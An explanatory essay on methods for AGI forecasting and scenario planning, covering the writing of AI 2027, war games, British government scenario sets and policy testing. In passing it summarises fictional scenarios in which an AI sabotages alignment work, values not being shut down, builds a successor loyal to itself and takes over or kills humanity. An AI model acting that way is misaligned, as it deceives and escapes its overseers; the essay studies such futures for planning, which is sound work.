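A forecaster is *well calibrated* if things they call 10 percent likely happen about 10 percent of the time. Anyone can check this for a weather forecaster by counting how often it rained on days with a 10 percent forecast. AGI forecasts can't be checked this way because we have no comparable set of AGI outcomes to count. A 50 percent forecast of extinction may have been reasonable even if humanity survives, and nobody will be left to score the forecasts if it doesn't.

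Waiting a year would do little to settle disagreements about these estimates. Suppose one person gives a 1 percent chance of an AI takeover in the next year and another gives 10 percent. If no takeover happens, the first person will have given that outcome a 99 percent chance and the second 90 percent. The outcome favors the first person's estimate by a ratio of only 1.1 to 1, which should hardly change anyone's mind.

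People are also bad at expressing very small risks. In a survey that FRI published in 2023, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5 percent when respondents answered in percentages. When they answered in the form "1 in X", it was roughly 1 in 15 million, about 750,000 times lower. Specialists may be more consistent, but nobody can check which of their answers is closer to the truth.

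The estimates are still useful for identifying what people disagree about, as the comparison between Carlsmith and the superforecasters shows. But Sarma and colleagues warn that AGI forecasting has no resolved forecasts to calibrate against, and advise planners to use forecasts to structure scenarios instead of basing a plan on one number.

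## How a single detailed scenario is written

A detailed scenario specifies who makes the decisions, what they know and how much time they have, all of which a probability of disaster leaves out. Its writers therefore have to decide hundreds of details that nobody can know. The best-documented example is *AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean published in April 2025 after the blogger Scott Alexander rewrote their text. In August 2026 Lifland discussed many of their choices in a long podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*.

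The story follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company that uses its AI systems to speed up AI research. In early 2027 China steals the weights (the numbers that make up the trained network) of OpenBrain's best model, and by March AI can do all of the company's coding. This automation leads to an *intelligence explosion*, a rapid rise in AI capability caused by AI systems doing AI research. OpenBrain's researchers find signs that a model called Agent-4 is sabotaging their alignment work, and someone leaks their memo to the *New York Times*. A committee of company and government officials must then decide whether to stop using Agent-4 while a Chinese rival is only two months behind. In the "race" ending, they keep using it. Agent-4 designs a successor loyal to itself, AI systems take over running the government and the economy, and in 2030 they kill almost everyone with a biological weapon.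 In the "slowdown" ending, OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down and switches to a safer design, and its later systems turn out to be aligned.

### One period at a time

The team wrote the period up to mid-2025 first, asked what would happen next, wrote that, and continued until they reached an ending. Then they threw the draft away and did it all again. They were not trying to reach any particular ending.

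Working forward like this stops an author from skipping to an outcome without explaining it. If a company is to lose control of its AI in late 2027, the earlier periods have to show why it trusted the system, who noticed a problem and why nobody acted. The advantage of starting again is that the authors now know which early details matter. The 2026 chapters describe how weak OpenBrain's security is, which prepares the reader for the theft. The risk is that authors who know the ending will add whatever early details it requires.

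Kokotajlo says he learns things from writing this way. In Sun's interview *forecasts vs. fiction (ft. daniel kokotajlo)* (2025), he recalls writing an earlier, private scenario while working at OpenAI and realizing that once one company pulls ahead, rivals a few months behind have a reason to raise the alarm about safety and demand regulation. When the idea reappears in *AI 2027*, the trailing companies ask for rules to slow OpenBrain down but fail because the president is on its side, and a reader can find this believable without accepting any of the scenario's dates.

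Lifland wrote the first version in early 2024, and the draft that became *AI 2027* dates from that December. More than 100 people commented on that draft, and the team spent a couple of months responding. In *About Us*, the AI Futures Project thanks people who reviewed the text at some stage, including many AI safety researchers and Gary Marcus, a well-known critic of claims that AGI is close. These reviewers did not necessarily agree with the text.

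The team asked think-tank staff and congressional aides in Washington about politics, but none of them knew who would win the 2028 presidential election, so the team picked J. D. Vance as a best guess. An earlier draft had California's AI safety bill, SB 1047, becoming law, and the team had to change that when it didn't.

Alexander then rewrote several drafts to make them more engaging. Kokotajlo maintains that the events remained the team's best guess, and Lifland thinks the rewriting contributed a lot to the scenario's success. Because of the rewriting, readers can't judge how much research went into a passage by how vivid it is.

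Kokotajlo estimates that the project took five people more than half a year of full-time work. He also recommends a much quicker version, in which each person in a group spends three hours writing a scenario and then reads the others'. Two people who have written scenarios with dated events can find out what they disagree about by looking for the point where their stories diverge.

### Which research drove the story

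*AI 2027* came with research supplements on computing power, AI goals, the date of key breakthroughs, the speed of progress after them, and security. According to Lifland, the supplements on computing power and AI goals shaped the plot, while those on dates and speed mostly explained choices the team had already made.

The team worked out most of the computing figures early and put them straight into the scenario. OpenAI used about 2 × 10²⁵ calculations to train GPT-4, and OpenBrain uses 4 × 10²⁷, 200 times as many, to train its fictional Agent-1. Such figures are a good starting point because companies plan data centers well ahead. They are also easy to correct later because a modest change in the number of chips rarely changes the plot.

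The date came from Kokotajlo's judgment. When the writing began, he thought AI systems were already good at most things except long tasks, where they have to notice their mistakes and change their plans. Developers had done little training aimed at this skill, and he thought increasing it by a few factors of ten might be enough. He also couldn't find a benchmark he expected to remain unsolved after 2027.

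METR's measurements of task length appeared later, and Lifland used them in the supplement on dates. The length of the tasks that AI systems could handle had doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2024, and about every four months after that. Lifland's original model gave a 45 percent chance that the doublings would continue at a steady pace, a 45 percent chance that each would take less time than the last, and a 10 percent chance that they would slow down.

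The date depends heavily on which of these is right. Suppose the next doubling takes four months and each one after it takes 10 percent less time than the one before. The total time for infinitely many doublings is then finite:

4 + 3.6 + 3.24 + … = 4 / (1 − 0.9) = 40 months

At that point the AI could handle tasks of any length. If each doubling took only 1 percent less time, the same sum would come to 400 months, or more than 33 years. (Lifland's model is more complicated, because it measures progress against computing power and better algorithms, not against the calendar.)

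Past data aren't enough to determine how quickly the doublings shorten, so Lifland relied partly on intuition. He thinks an AI needs fewer new skills to get from 100-year to 500-year tasks than from one-minute to five-minute tasks. He considers his estimate of that rate one of the method's two biggest weaknesses. The other is that people disagree widely about how long a task an AI must be able to handle before it can replace human programmers.

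The supplement on speed covers what happens after AI takes over coding. For each step, the authors estimated how long human researchers would need and then adjusted for help from AI. A step that would take people 20 months takes two if AI makes the work ten times as fast. In the race ending, AI takes over coding in March 2027 and all AI research in August, and superintelligence arrives in December. The team used the supplement to help decide how far apart to place these milestones, although they thought progress during 2027 could plausibly be up to about five times slower or faster.

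An error in the supplement on dates therefore damages the story less than critics might expect, because the story wasn't derived from the supplement. But the supplement also supports the date less than its length suggests. A model built after the answer was chosen is a useful check, because it can still show that the answer is absurd, but it isn't independent evidence that the answer is right.

The team had no comparable model for alignment, although the race ending depends on it. When asked how they decided the AI would be misaligned, Lifland said this was probably just the team's median view when they started. He also said he is confused about how likely alignment is to succeed.

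### Choosing the next event

The obvious rule for writing the next period is to include whatever is most likely to happen. Lifland explained to AXRP why this makes a story too calm. Suppose a certain kind of dramatic event has a 3 percent chance of happening in any given month. In every month the event probably doesn't happen, so a writer who follows the rule never includes it. But the chance that it happens at least once in 36 months is

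1 − 0.97³⁶ ≈ 0.67

The problem grows with the number of possible surprises. With ten independent kinds of event, each with a 3 percent monthly chance, the probability of a month without any is still 74 percent. Over three years, about 11 such events would occur on average, and the chance of none is roughly 1 in 58,000. A story built from the most likely version of each month is therefore extremely unlikely.

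Lifland's team tried to write in as much detail as they could while keeping the story plausible and not too normal, but they never worked out exactly what they were aiming for. He now thinks they should have included more surprises, though each surprise gives critics an improbable event to object to. A writer could instead list possible events with their probabilities and roll dice to decide which ones happen. That would produce a realistic number of surprises, but readers would find it hard to separate the author's views from chance.

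Which event is "most likely" also depends on how finely a writer divides the possibilities. Suppose a writer gives a 30 percent chance that an AI will have the goals its developers intended and a 10 percent chance to each of seven faulty goals. The intended goals are the most likely single outcome, even though the writer thinks a faulty goal is more likely than not. Lifland's team dealt with this by first choosing the answers they thought most likely to broad questions, such as whether the AI would be misaligned and how involved the government would be. They then filled in details that they knew were individually improbable.

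They listed hypotheses about what the AI's goals would be, then forced themselves to pick one. In the story, the AI comes to value things that help with almost any goal, such as knowledge, influence and not being shut down, for their own sake. Lifland recalls giving this hypothesis a probability of "maybe 10% or 20%".

Such a low figure matters less if the other faulty goals would lead to a similar ending. Lifland believes they mostly would, because people would have little protection after handing everything over to misaligned AI systems. Someone who thinks many faulty goals would be fairly harmless has reason to doubt the race ending itself, not just this detail.

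### Why there are two endings

The AI 2027 team finished the race ending first and considered it more likely. They then returned to the committee's decision and wrote a branch in which humans stay in control. Lifland says they wanted to see what would have to be different for things to go well. They also worried that a single ending would make them look more certain than they were.

The slowdown ending still depends on luck. OpenBrain's lead of only a few months is too short to check thoroughly whether its new systems are aligned, but they turn out to be. Alexander writes in *Introducing AI 2027* (2025) that even if alignment succeeds, power by default ends up with a "double-digit number" of technology executives and US officials. The team added a warning that it recommends neither branch.

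For a while the team tried to write a safer version, in which humanity would survive even if alignment took much longer than two or three months to solve. They couldn't make it believable. A long pause by one American company would let China take the lead, and a joint pause would require a treaty that neither government had prepared for. Lifland considers this failure one of the useful results of the exercise.

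This result applies to a particular starting point, though. By October 2027 in the story, China has stolen a model, its leading company is two months behind, and Agent-4 runs much of OpenBrain's daily business. Governments that acted a year or two earlier would have more options. Kokotajlo told Sun in 2025 that the team was working on more branches that would split from the main story earlier, and *AI 2040: Plan A* later showed a much longer delay. A handful of writers failing to find a safe route from one bad position is only weak evidence that none exists.

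### Was 2027 a mode or a median?

People have argued about what the year in the title meant. The *mode* is the most likely value, and the *median* is the value with half the probability on each side. The two usually differ for the length of a project, because a project can easily take several times longer than expected but its length can't be less than zero.

Suppose the path to superintelligence has three stages, and the length of each follows a *lognormal* distribution, which means that the logarithm of the length follows a bell curve. Each stage has a median of 12 months and a σ of 0.8, where σ is the standard deviation of the logarithm. About two times out of three, a stage then takes between 5 and 27 months. The mode for one stage is

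12 × e^(−0.8²) ≈ 6.3 months

A writer who gives each of a scenario's three stages its most likely length gets a total of 19 months, and one who uses the median lengths gets 36. If the stages are independent, both totals are too short. The median total is then about 43 months, because a slow stage can add far more time than a fast one can save. The chance of finishing all three stages within 19 months is only about 4 percent.

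But the stages are probably not independent. Lifland expects them to be closely linked because they all depend on how much capability developers get from a given amount of computing power and research, which is unknown. If AI takes over coding sooner than expected, the later steps are probably easier than expected too. In the extreme case, all three stages always take equally long. The table compares this case with independent stages.

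| | Independent stages | Stages always equally long |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of the three modes | 19 months | 19 months |
| Mode of the total | about 34 months | 19 months |
| Sum of the three medians | 36 months | 36 months |
| Median of the total | about 43 months | 36 months |
| Chance of finishing within 19 months | about 4% | about 21% |

When the stages are linked, a scenario in which they all go fast is much more plausible. The links also widen the gap between the mode and the median, so it is more important to know which one an author used.

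The year in *AI 2027* was originally close to Kokotajlo's median. According to Alexander, that median moved from 2027 to 2028 before publication. The team kept the date because 2027 was still Kokotajlo's mode and changing it would have been annoying. Lifland's median for AGI was around 2031. Alexander suggested reading the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning there was roughly a one in five chance of things moving at least that quickly. In November 2025 the team added a note to the website saying that 2027 had been their mode and their medians were somewhat later.

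The authors were open about this from the start, but the most likely year is a poor choice for a title, because most people who see a year there will assume that the authors expect the event by then. Even the most likely year may not be very likely. In the example with linked stages, the most likely 12-month window contains only about 22 percent of the probability.

The team also left other outdated details in place because of the work needed to rewrite them. When they began, OpenAI seemed to be clearly ahead, so they gave OpenBrain a comfortable lead over its American rivals. By the time they published, a closer race looked more likely, but changing the lead would have affected the whole story. AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) explores a closer race, with two American competitors only one month behind OpenBrain.

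### Playing events forward

When the team reached the strangest parts of 2027, they stopped writing and ran *tabletop exercises*, war games in which participants act as companies, governments or AI systems and play out what happens next. Each major character has a player who is pursuing a goal and can refuse to cooperate, whereas an author writing alone can easily make every character do what the plot needs.

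There is some evidence that this helps. *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox, 2019) cites research on predicting people's decisions in conflicts. Experts and novices both did very badly when simply told to imagine themselves in the other person's position. Groups that acted out the roles and dealt with one another predicted the real decisions much more accurately. However, those conflicts were between people, and nobody has tested whether the method works for a world with AGI.

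Kokotajlo's favorite discovery from the war games concerns lie detectors, which nobody on the team had been thinking about before. In one game, the players asked their very capable AI systems to build a reliable one. American and Chinese leaders could then be questioned every day about whether they were breaking a treaty, which allowed an agreement that neither side would otherwise have trusted. But the president also used it to test officials for loyalty. Many failed, and the country went through a coup and a countercoup.

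The team's standard exercise takes four hours and suits 8 to 14 people. The story starts in April 2027, when an American company has just built an AI that outperforms the best human programmers and China has stolen a copy. Most games end with superintelligence. Players always launch cyberattacks, China sometimes invades Taiwan, and a few games have escalated to a third world war.

Every game assumes the starting position, so these results are not evidence of whether it will ever come about. The method is also somewhat circular, because the exercises helped the team write the scenario, and the scenario supplies the opening of the exercise. If players regularly end up in a race, the opening may be the cause, since it already has them racing.

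### Intelligence Rising

Avin and colleagues spent two years developing a different game, now called Intelligence Rising, and ran it more than 30 times with groups of 3 to 70 people. A typical game has four to eight turns, each covering one or two years. The players negotiate and then choose their actions, some secret and some public. A facilitator decides what happens, sometimes using random numbers, and describes the new state of the world.

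Under the rules, players should act realistically but not so cautiously that the story becomes too calm. About one action in ten should be something they think has only a 10 percent chance of happening in reality. One early game ended in 2035 with unemployment at 17.1 percent, a basic income that kept most people content, and a newly built AGI. Estimates of the chance that the AGI was safe ranged from 25 to 75 percent.

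Players in the early games could attempt almost anything, which made it hard to find patterns. Avin and colleagues therefore wrote a more structured version with eight roles. Four players lead the American and Chinese governments, and four run Alphabet, Tencent and their AI laboratories. Each organization has a limited supply of research talent, which it assigns to projects on a chart of technologies. Players roll one die for each unit of talent to determine whether a project succeeds.

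In almost all of these games, the players kept using all the resources they could spare to develop more advanced AI, even when the benefits were unclear and earlier advances had already caused instability. Yet a good outcome for everyone often required them to cooperate on safety and limit the most destabilizing uses of AI. Agreements were easier to reach when cooperation began early or when players recognized a common threat, such as a major accident. Such a threat could even lead players to forgive earlier spying and sabotage.

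This resembles the racing model of Armstrong and colleagues, in which each team takes risks that all of them would prefer to avoid. In the games, though, a frightening event can change the players' minds partway through. A simple model would also miss how some players reacted once AI had opened up many lines of research. They felt overwhelmed and picked one at random or settled for whatever seemed good enough. Avin and colleagues suspect that real decision-makers could have the same trouble if AI progress speeds up.

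The game's rules may explain part of the racing result. The designers made talent scarce partly to create tension between the players, and a chart of technologies encourages people to advance along it. Stopping research also makes the game less interesting for a player, while a real company that stops may avoid a disaster. The finding about cooperation is a little more informative, since players cooperated in some games even though the rules made it difficult.

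The results also call for caution because they come from a small number of structured games whose rules were still changing. Many players had some idea of what an American president wants but knew little about how a technology executive thinks, which weakens any conclusion about companies. Nearly all the roles are powerful people, so the games provide little evidence of how workers or voters would respond. The game also assumes fast technological progress, partly to make play more exciting, and Avin and colleagues tell players about this bias after every session.

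### Larger programs and what they can show

RAND has since run such exercises on a much larger scale. Girven, a RAND researcher, reports that 52 two-hour sessions, based on nine crisis scenarios, totaled more than 1,400 hours of play, which works out to about 13 players per session. RAND's Center for the Geopolitics of AGI now reports hundreds of simulations.

These "Day After AGI" exercises begin in the middle of a crisis. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes each crisis as both an immediate threat to American security or the economy and a sign that the world may be heading toward a transformative AI future. A simulated national security adviser leads the discussion. A scenario writer can use such a session to check a single scene, for example by seeing which facts officials ask for first.

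*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten exercises in which 119 participants dealt with a pandemic that began when someone accidentally released a virus designed by AI. Many of the players were senior officials or specialists, which removes one weakness of the early Intelligence Rising games. But they knew that nobody would die if they chose badly, and they had only two hours to imagine a government under real pressure.

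Repeating a game many times does not survey the possible futures, because every session of a scenario starts from the same opening, chosen by its writers, and often follows much the same rules. Some series are also very short. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) summarizes four runs in which a simulated committee of the National Security Council advised on a crisis. Suppose all four committees had made the same choice and were a fair sample of the committees that might one day face the real decision. At the usual 95 percent confidence, up to about 53 percent of such committees could still choose differently.

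A pattern is more convincing if it also appears under different rules. If players still raced in a game that gave them other ways to succeed and started with no rival close behind, the racing could no longer be attributed to the game's design. Until someone runs that comparison, a scenario writer can include a surprising move, such as the lie detector, as a possibility, but can't infer its probability from how often players come up with it.

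## How a set of contrasting scenarios is built

A detailed scenario such as *AI 2027* follows one course of events, or two if it branches. An exploratory set covers more possible futures in less detail. To build one, writers pick a few factors that could turn out very differently, combine them in several ways, and write a story for each combination.

### From nuclear war to the oil crisis

Herman Kahn, a physicist at RAND who studied nuclear war, helped turn scenarios into a planning tool in the 1950s. No two nuclear powers had ever fought a nuclear war, so he had no record to extrapolate from and instead wrote out how one might begin and escalate. Kahn and Anthony Wiener later defined a scenario as a hypothetical sequence of events that focuses attention on causes and decision points (Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi, *Polyscene*, 2026).

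Businesses had more reason to try the method once their forecasts began to fail. Pierre Wack, who helped develop scenario planning at the oil company Shell, wrote in *Scenarios* (1985) that forecasts had worked reasonably well in the stable 1950s and 1960s, but large errors became more common from the early 1970s. Wack was a former magazine editor, and according to Harvard Business Review (2013) he concentrated on telling plausible stories about how the world around Shell might develop.

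Shell's senior executives had the first oil-price scenarios by mid-1971. The planners saw that power was moving from the buyers of oil to the sellers. Polytechnique Insights' *Case study how Shell anticipated the 1973 oil crisis* explains that price and supply would then depend on the political choices of producing countries as well as on reserves and drilling. In some of Shell's scenarios these countries restricted supply, while in another there was no crisis and growth continued.

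In October 1973, Egypt and Syria attacked Israel. Arab producers cut their oil output and stopped selling to the United States, and the price of oil roughly quadrupled within months. Shell's executives had already thought through a shortage, but Abdelwahed and colleagues point out that Shell's scenarios had been about producers' revenues and oil supply, not war.

strategy+business, a management magazine, credits scenario planning with alerting Shell's directors to the 1973 crisis in advance. Harvard Business Review is more careful, writing that the planners had envisioned the decade's crises "to some extent". The careful version is better supported. Since the set also included a future without a crisis, the directors knew that a shortage was possible and how it might come about, but they did not have a forecast of one.

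### How the British government got from 32 combinations to five

The Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2024) describes a more systematic method, which the office used in 2023 with help from more than 70 experts. The office first looked for *critical uncertainties*, factors that greatly affect the outcome but whose values are unknown. A factor that matters but is fairly predictable, such as some further improvement in the best AI models, is part of the background in every scenario.

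The experts' first list had 27 uncertainties, which the office grouped into five: how capable AI becomes, how open access to it is, how safe it is, how widely people use it, and how well countries cooperate. For each of the five, the office described two extreme but plausible outcomes for 2030, which gives 2⁵ = 32 combinations.

To shorten the list, the office used *morphological analysis*, a method for finding which outcomes of several factors can occur together. Analysts compare the outcomes two at a time and strike out every combination that contains an implausible pair. With five factors, they had 40 pairs to check, and 13 combinations remained. The experts then voted for the five they found most diverse and interesting, rather than the most likely.

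A smaller example shows how the striking out works. The Government Office for Science explains in its 2026 edition why some outcomes fit together badly. More capable AI tends to drive an arms race, which makes cooperation less likely. Security is hard to achieve without cooperation because it depends on international standards. Suppose a team treats both tendencies as strict rules.

| Capability | Security | Cooperation | Result |
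|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Low | Keep |
| Low | Low | High | Keep |
| Low | High | Low | Strike out: security without cooperation |
| Low | High | High | Keep |
| High | Low | Low | Keep |
| High | Low | High | Strike out: cooperation despite high capability |
| High | High | Low | Strike out: security without cooperation |
| High | High | High | Strike out: cooperation despite high capability |

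Four combinations remain, and none of them has AI that is both highly capable and secure, although neither rule is about that pair. Someone who read only the finished stories might conclude that very capable AI cannot be made secure, when the team had assumed this without noticing.

The office itself was less strict. Two of its 2023 scenarios combine high capability and high safety with low cooperation, a combination these rules would have removed. The set of scenarios therefore depends as much on which pairs are judged "implausible" as on which factors are chosen, and experts could reasonably disagree about which pairs are implausible.

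### The 2026 update

The office published a new set in June 2026. It made job displacement a sixth uncertainty, because how widely people use AI and how many jobs it replaces are different questions. It also scored each factor from 1 to 5, which allows 5⁶ = 15,625 combinations. From these, the office developed five stories.

| Scenario | Capability | Access | Security | Adoption | Job displacement | Cooperation |
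|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

A score of 1 is not the lowest value imaginable, because even in Slow Burn, AI in 2030 is substantially more capable than in early 2026 and writes nearly all code.

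The most useful comparisons are between scenarios with the same level of AI capability. In both Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy, AI can do most tasks a remote worker can. In the first, people stay involved in most of the work and unemployment is stable. In the second, two American companies dominate the market, firms automate many of these jobs, and only half of the people who lose their jobs find new ones. If both stories are plausible, a labor minister can learn little about unemployment from a forecast of AI capability alone.

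The set also has no scenario in which AI that outperforms experts at almost everything stays under control. Take-Off is the only scenario with AI that powerful, and in it the leading system has secretly developed goals of its own.

None of the stories includes any response from the British government, because officials use the set to test policies and could not see what a policy would change if the story already contained it. In its 2023 report, the office called it implausible that the government would do nothing before 2030. It also left out futures that were mostly favorable, because experts thought these would require new policies. For the 2026 set, it added Augmented Growth to balance risks and opportunities better.

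The office gives no probabilities and lists several other limits. The six factors do not focus on social effects such as loneliness or the quality of jobs. The stories generally assume that people will use AI more as it gets better, but laws, costs or distrust could prevent that. Shortages of energy or computing power could also hold AI back in many futures. The office also warns that METR's measurements, one of the office's sources on capability, come from structured tasks such as software engineering and do not directly cover messier work.

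### Five stories with ten endings

The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), the European think tank behind the five futures by Özcan and colleagues, used a similar method but organized its stories differently. It started with 25 factors and kept nine, dropping those that were mainly causes of others on the list, such as a global economic crisis, and those that were mainly effects, such as job losses. It then turned each remaining factor into a yes-or-no question with a threshold, such as whether AI agents can make the whole AI research process at least three times faster. Nine such questions have 2⁹ = 512 possible combinations of answers.

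CFG checked groups of three answers as well as pairs, which can catch contradictions that pairs miss. Suppose one developer is at least a year ahead of all others, and the best American developer is less than a year ahead of the best Chinese one. Both could be true if an international consortium had the lead, but CFG judged that this would require an international agreement. The two answers together therefore contradict a third, that there is no such agreement.

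CFG also removed some consistent futures, such as one in which anyone can download powerful AI models and no large-scale misuse follows. CFG says it left this future out "not because it is unlikely" but because misuse matters more to policymakers and the set had to stay small. A future's absence from a scenario set is therefore not evidence that it won't happen.

The Centre for Future Generations (CFG) grouped what was left into about ten narratives and revised them using comments from 20 experts. *The future of AI* presents the result as five main stories, each with two endings. The stories differ in how fast AI improves and in whether one developer or several lead.

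In the story called Plateau, progress slows and a leading company bets on one last enormous training run in 2027. In one ending, the new model is only slightly better, investors pull out, and cheap, modest AI gradually becomes part of everyday life. In the other, the run succeeds, and a rival soon releases a similar model for anyone to download. A research group breaks the downloadable model's safeguards, uncensored versions spread online, and hackers use them in a wave of cyberattacks.

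Paired endings make it easier to see which event causes the outcomes to differ, whereas any two of the British scenarios differ in several ways at once. But the ten endings share only five beginnings, so if Plateau is wrong about why progress slows, both of its endings are less credible.

### Handling millions of combinations

Each additional factor multiplies the number of combinations. Convergence Analysis, an AI research organization, cites a study of European competition law whose factors allowed 486. That was too many to work through by hand, so the researchers looked at each factor separately, which is much quicker but misses interactions between factors. For instance, someone might prefer AGI in 20 years to AGI in five, but prefer the earlier date if alignment turns out to be easy.

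Twenty yes-or-no factors allow more than a million combinations but only 760 pairs of outcomes, so checking pairs takes less work than checking every combination. But thousands of combinations may still pass, which is too many to write a useful story for each.

Kilian, Ventura and Bailey (2022), in *Examining The Differential Risk from High-Level Artificial Intelligence*, tried to solve this by clustering. They used 14 factors, including how quickly AI improves, who develops it and how well governments cooperate. Four of the factors have four possible values and ten have three, which gives

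4⁴ × 3¹⁰ = 15,116,544 combinations

The researchers surveyed people ranging from AI specialists to enthusiasts with basic knowledge, and received 79 sets of ratings for how likely each value was and 42 for how much impact it would have. They then averaged the ratings of the values in each pair. The k-means algorithm, which sorts items into a chosen number of groups with similar scores, put the pairs into four groups, and each group became a scenario. The most dangerous scenario, Emergence, describes a sudden jump in AI capability during an arms race.

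Averaging the likelihoods of two outcomes doesn't give the probability that both will happen. Respondents gave AGI a likelihood of 51 percent and a "competitive takeoff", in which governments and companies race to build advanced AI, 55 percent. The paper averages these and gives the pair 53 percent. But the probability that both happen can't be higher than that of the less likely one, 51 percent, and it would be about 28 percent if the two were independent.

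Another weakness of grouping by score is that unrelated developments can have similar scores. Emergence, for example, combines a fast takeoff with leadership by an Asian power. Respondents thought both would have a large impact, but that is no reason to expect them to occur together. Convergence Analysis adds that the four scenarios summarize expert forecasts, so they predict the future only as well as those forecasts do. The survey is more useful as a record of which developments worried people in 2022.

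Polyscene, a program Abdelwahed and colleagues presented in October 2026, builds scenarios from events instead of from a list of final conditions. An analyst describes the actors, what they want, and what has to be true before each possible action. The analyst also chooses which outcomes to distinguish and how many events a story may contain. The program then finds every outcome that a believable chain of events can reach within that limit, and produces one story for each. It rejects stories that contradict themselves or in which someone acts without a reason.

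They tried it on possible wars among six countries, starting from the situation on January 1, 2021. Six countries form 15 pairs, so there are 2¹⁵ = 32,768 possible combinations of pairs at war. With a limit of five events, the program found eight combinations, involving five pairs. By the start of 2026, three of those five pairs had fought (Russia and Ukraine, Iran and Israel, and Iran and the United States), and none of the ten pairs that the program left at peace had.

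This is less impressive than it sounds, because the program's starting data already classified seven pairs as hostile or tense, including all three that later fought. The researchers also built the model after the wars had begun, and they do not present the comparison as a standalone test. Some of the stories are also odd. In the one about Russia and Ukraine, Ukraine asks Iran for help against Russia before the invasion.

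The program also depends on people to list the possible events. It can search that list more thoroughly than a workshop can, but it can't include an event that nobody has described to it. In a second test, on shipping, it correctly found that ships might avoid the Panama Canal, but it sent them around the tip of South America. The shipping company Maersk in fact moved some of its cargo across Panama by rail, which the researchers had not listed as an option. Missing options would be a bigger problem for AGI, where people disagree about what could happen at all.

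### Should scenarios have probabilities?

CFG decided not to give its scenarios probabilities because it wanted policymakers to think about each future and the decisions that could lead to it. Abdelwahed and colleagues also refuse to rank their stories, so that familiar futures get no advantage over strange ones. An earlier IBM program ranked its scenarios using analysts' estimates of how likely each event was.

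Convergence Analysis explains why planners can't entirely avoid judging which scenarios are more likely. A strategy that works in every scenario would be ideal, but most strategies work in some and fail in others, so choosing between them depends on that judgment.

Climate researchers have argued for decades about whether scenarios should come with probabilities. In 2000 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science, published 40 scenarios for future greenhouse gas emissions without saying how likely any of them was. The climate scientist Stephen Schneider objected that policymakers need probabilities to judge how serious a danger is. He warned that if experts didn't provide them, people who knew less would make up their own. Arnulf Grübler and Nebojsa Nakicenovic, who had worked on the scenarios, replied that future emissions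 depend on human choices and that nobody can measure how often each outcome occurs, as they could in a repeated experiment. They thought probabilities based on expert opinion would hide the uncertainty.

The way people used a later scenario, RCP8.5, supports Schneider's warning. It is named for the extra energy that greenhouse gases would trap by 2100, 8.5 watts per square meter. Researchers developed it in 2011 to represent a high-emissions future without climate policy, and it was the highest of four standard pathways. Many studies and news reports came to call it "business as usual", as if it were the expected result of carrying on as before.

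In 2020 Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters called this label misleading. RCP8.5 required coal use to grow about fivefold by the end of the century, which had become very unlikely. They wanted researchers to describe it as an unlikely worst case. Christopher Schwalm and colleagues defended the pathway the same year, noting that total carbon dioxide emissions since 2005 had stayed within 1 percent of it. They considered it a good guide up to mid-century. The close match since 2005 is weak evidence about 2100, though, because the four pathways differ little in their early years. In 2021 the IPCC described the likelihood of such high emissions as low.

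Probabilities might not have solved the problem. In 2011 coal use was growing quickly and solar power was still expensive, so experts might have given RCP8.5 a fairly high probability that would later have gone out of date. An unlikely scenario can also be worth studying. Engineers who design a sea wall need to know about bad cases as well as the expected one.

Readers of AI scenarios could make the same kind of mistake. Someone who sees five British scenarios without probabilities may give each a 20 percent chance, or assume that the government expects the middle one. A reasonable compromise would be to give no probabilities for the individual scenarios, but publish a dated range of expert estimates for the three broad paths behind them, in which AI progress slows, continues or takes off. Officials can discover that a plan fails in Take-Off without these estimates, but they need some idea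 of the odds to decide how much to spend on fixing it.

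## How scenarios are used to test plans

British officials test a policy by asking how well it would work in each of their five scenarios. The AI Futures Project instead takes one plan and tries to write a scenario in which it works.

### Scenario scrutiny

AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* set out this method in 2025. The writer takes a proposal and looks for a plausible series of events in which the proposal makes the world better. At each step, the writer asks what happens next and whether the world is in equilibrium, as the teams are in the racing model. If a company or government could gain by acting differently, the writer has to show it doing so or explain why it doesn't.

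Some proposals turn out to have little content when someone tries to write a scenario about them. A call for democratic, multinational development of AGI can leave out which countries take part and who decides what, but a scenario writer has to specify both. Other proposals rely on a bad analogy. Retraining helped workers after earlier waves of automation, but AGI could also do the jobs that workers would retrain for.

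People can also pursue a goal without saying what they would do after reaching it. Many people want the United States to beat China to AGI, but they rarely say what it should do next, a question the writer Gwern raises. The United States might have a year before China caught up, and it could use that year to sabotage Chinese AI programs, sell China access or simply enjoy the economic growth.

A plan may miss the main danger. Liability laws, for example, would make AI companies pay for the harm they cause. But in *AI 2027*, OpenBrain has to decide whether to keep using Agent-4 while a rival is two months behind, and the threat of a lawsuit would hardly affect that choice. Supporters of liability can answer that they are more worried about misuse, and that courts would still be there to enforce the law afterward. The group accepts this answer, so the result of the test depends on which scenario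 the writer thinks is plausible.

The group found a fault of this kind in its own work. In a draft of its next scenario, the United States and China agreed to pause AI development. The writers then realized that a robust agreement would be much harder without technology for checking what happens inside data centers, and much of that technology did not exist. They added a crash program earlier in the story to develop it, and changed their real policy priorities.

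Daniel Kokotajlo has since said, in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, that inspectors could visit data centers today and check that the chips are switched off. He sees the problem as cost, because chips that are off can't serve customers. The new technology would let them keep running.

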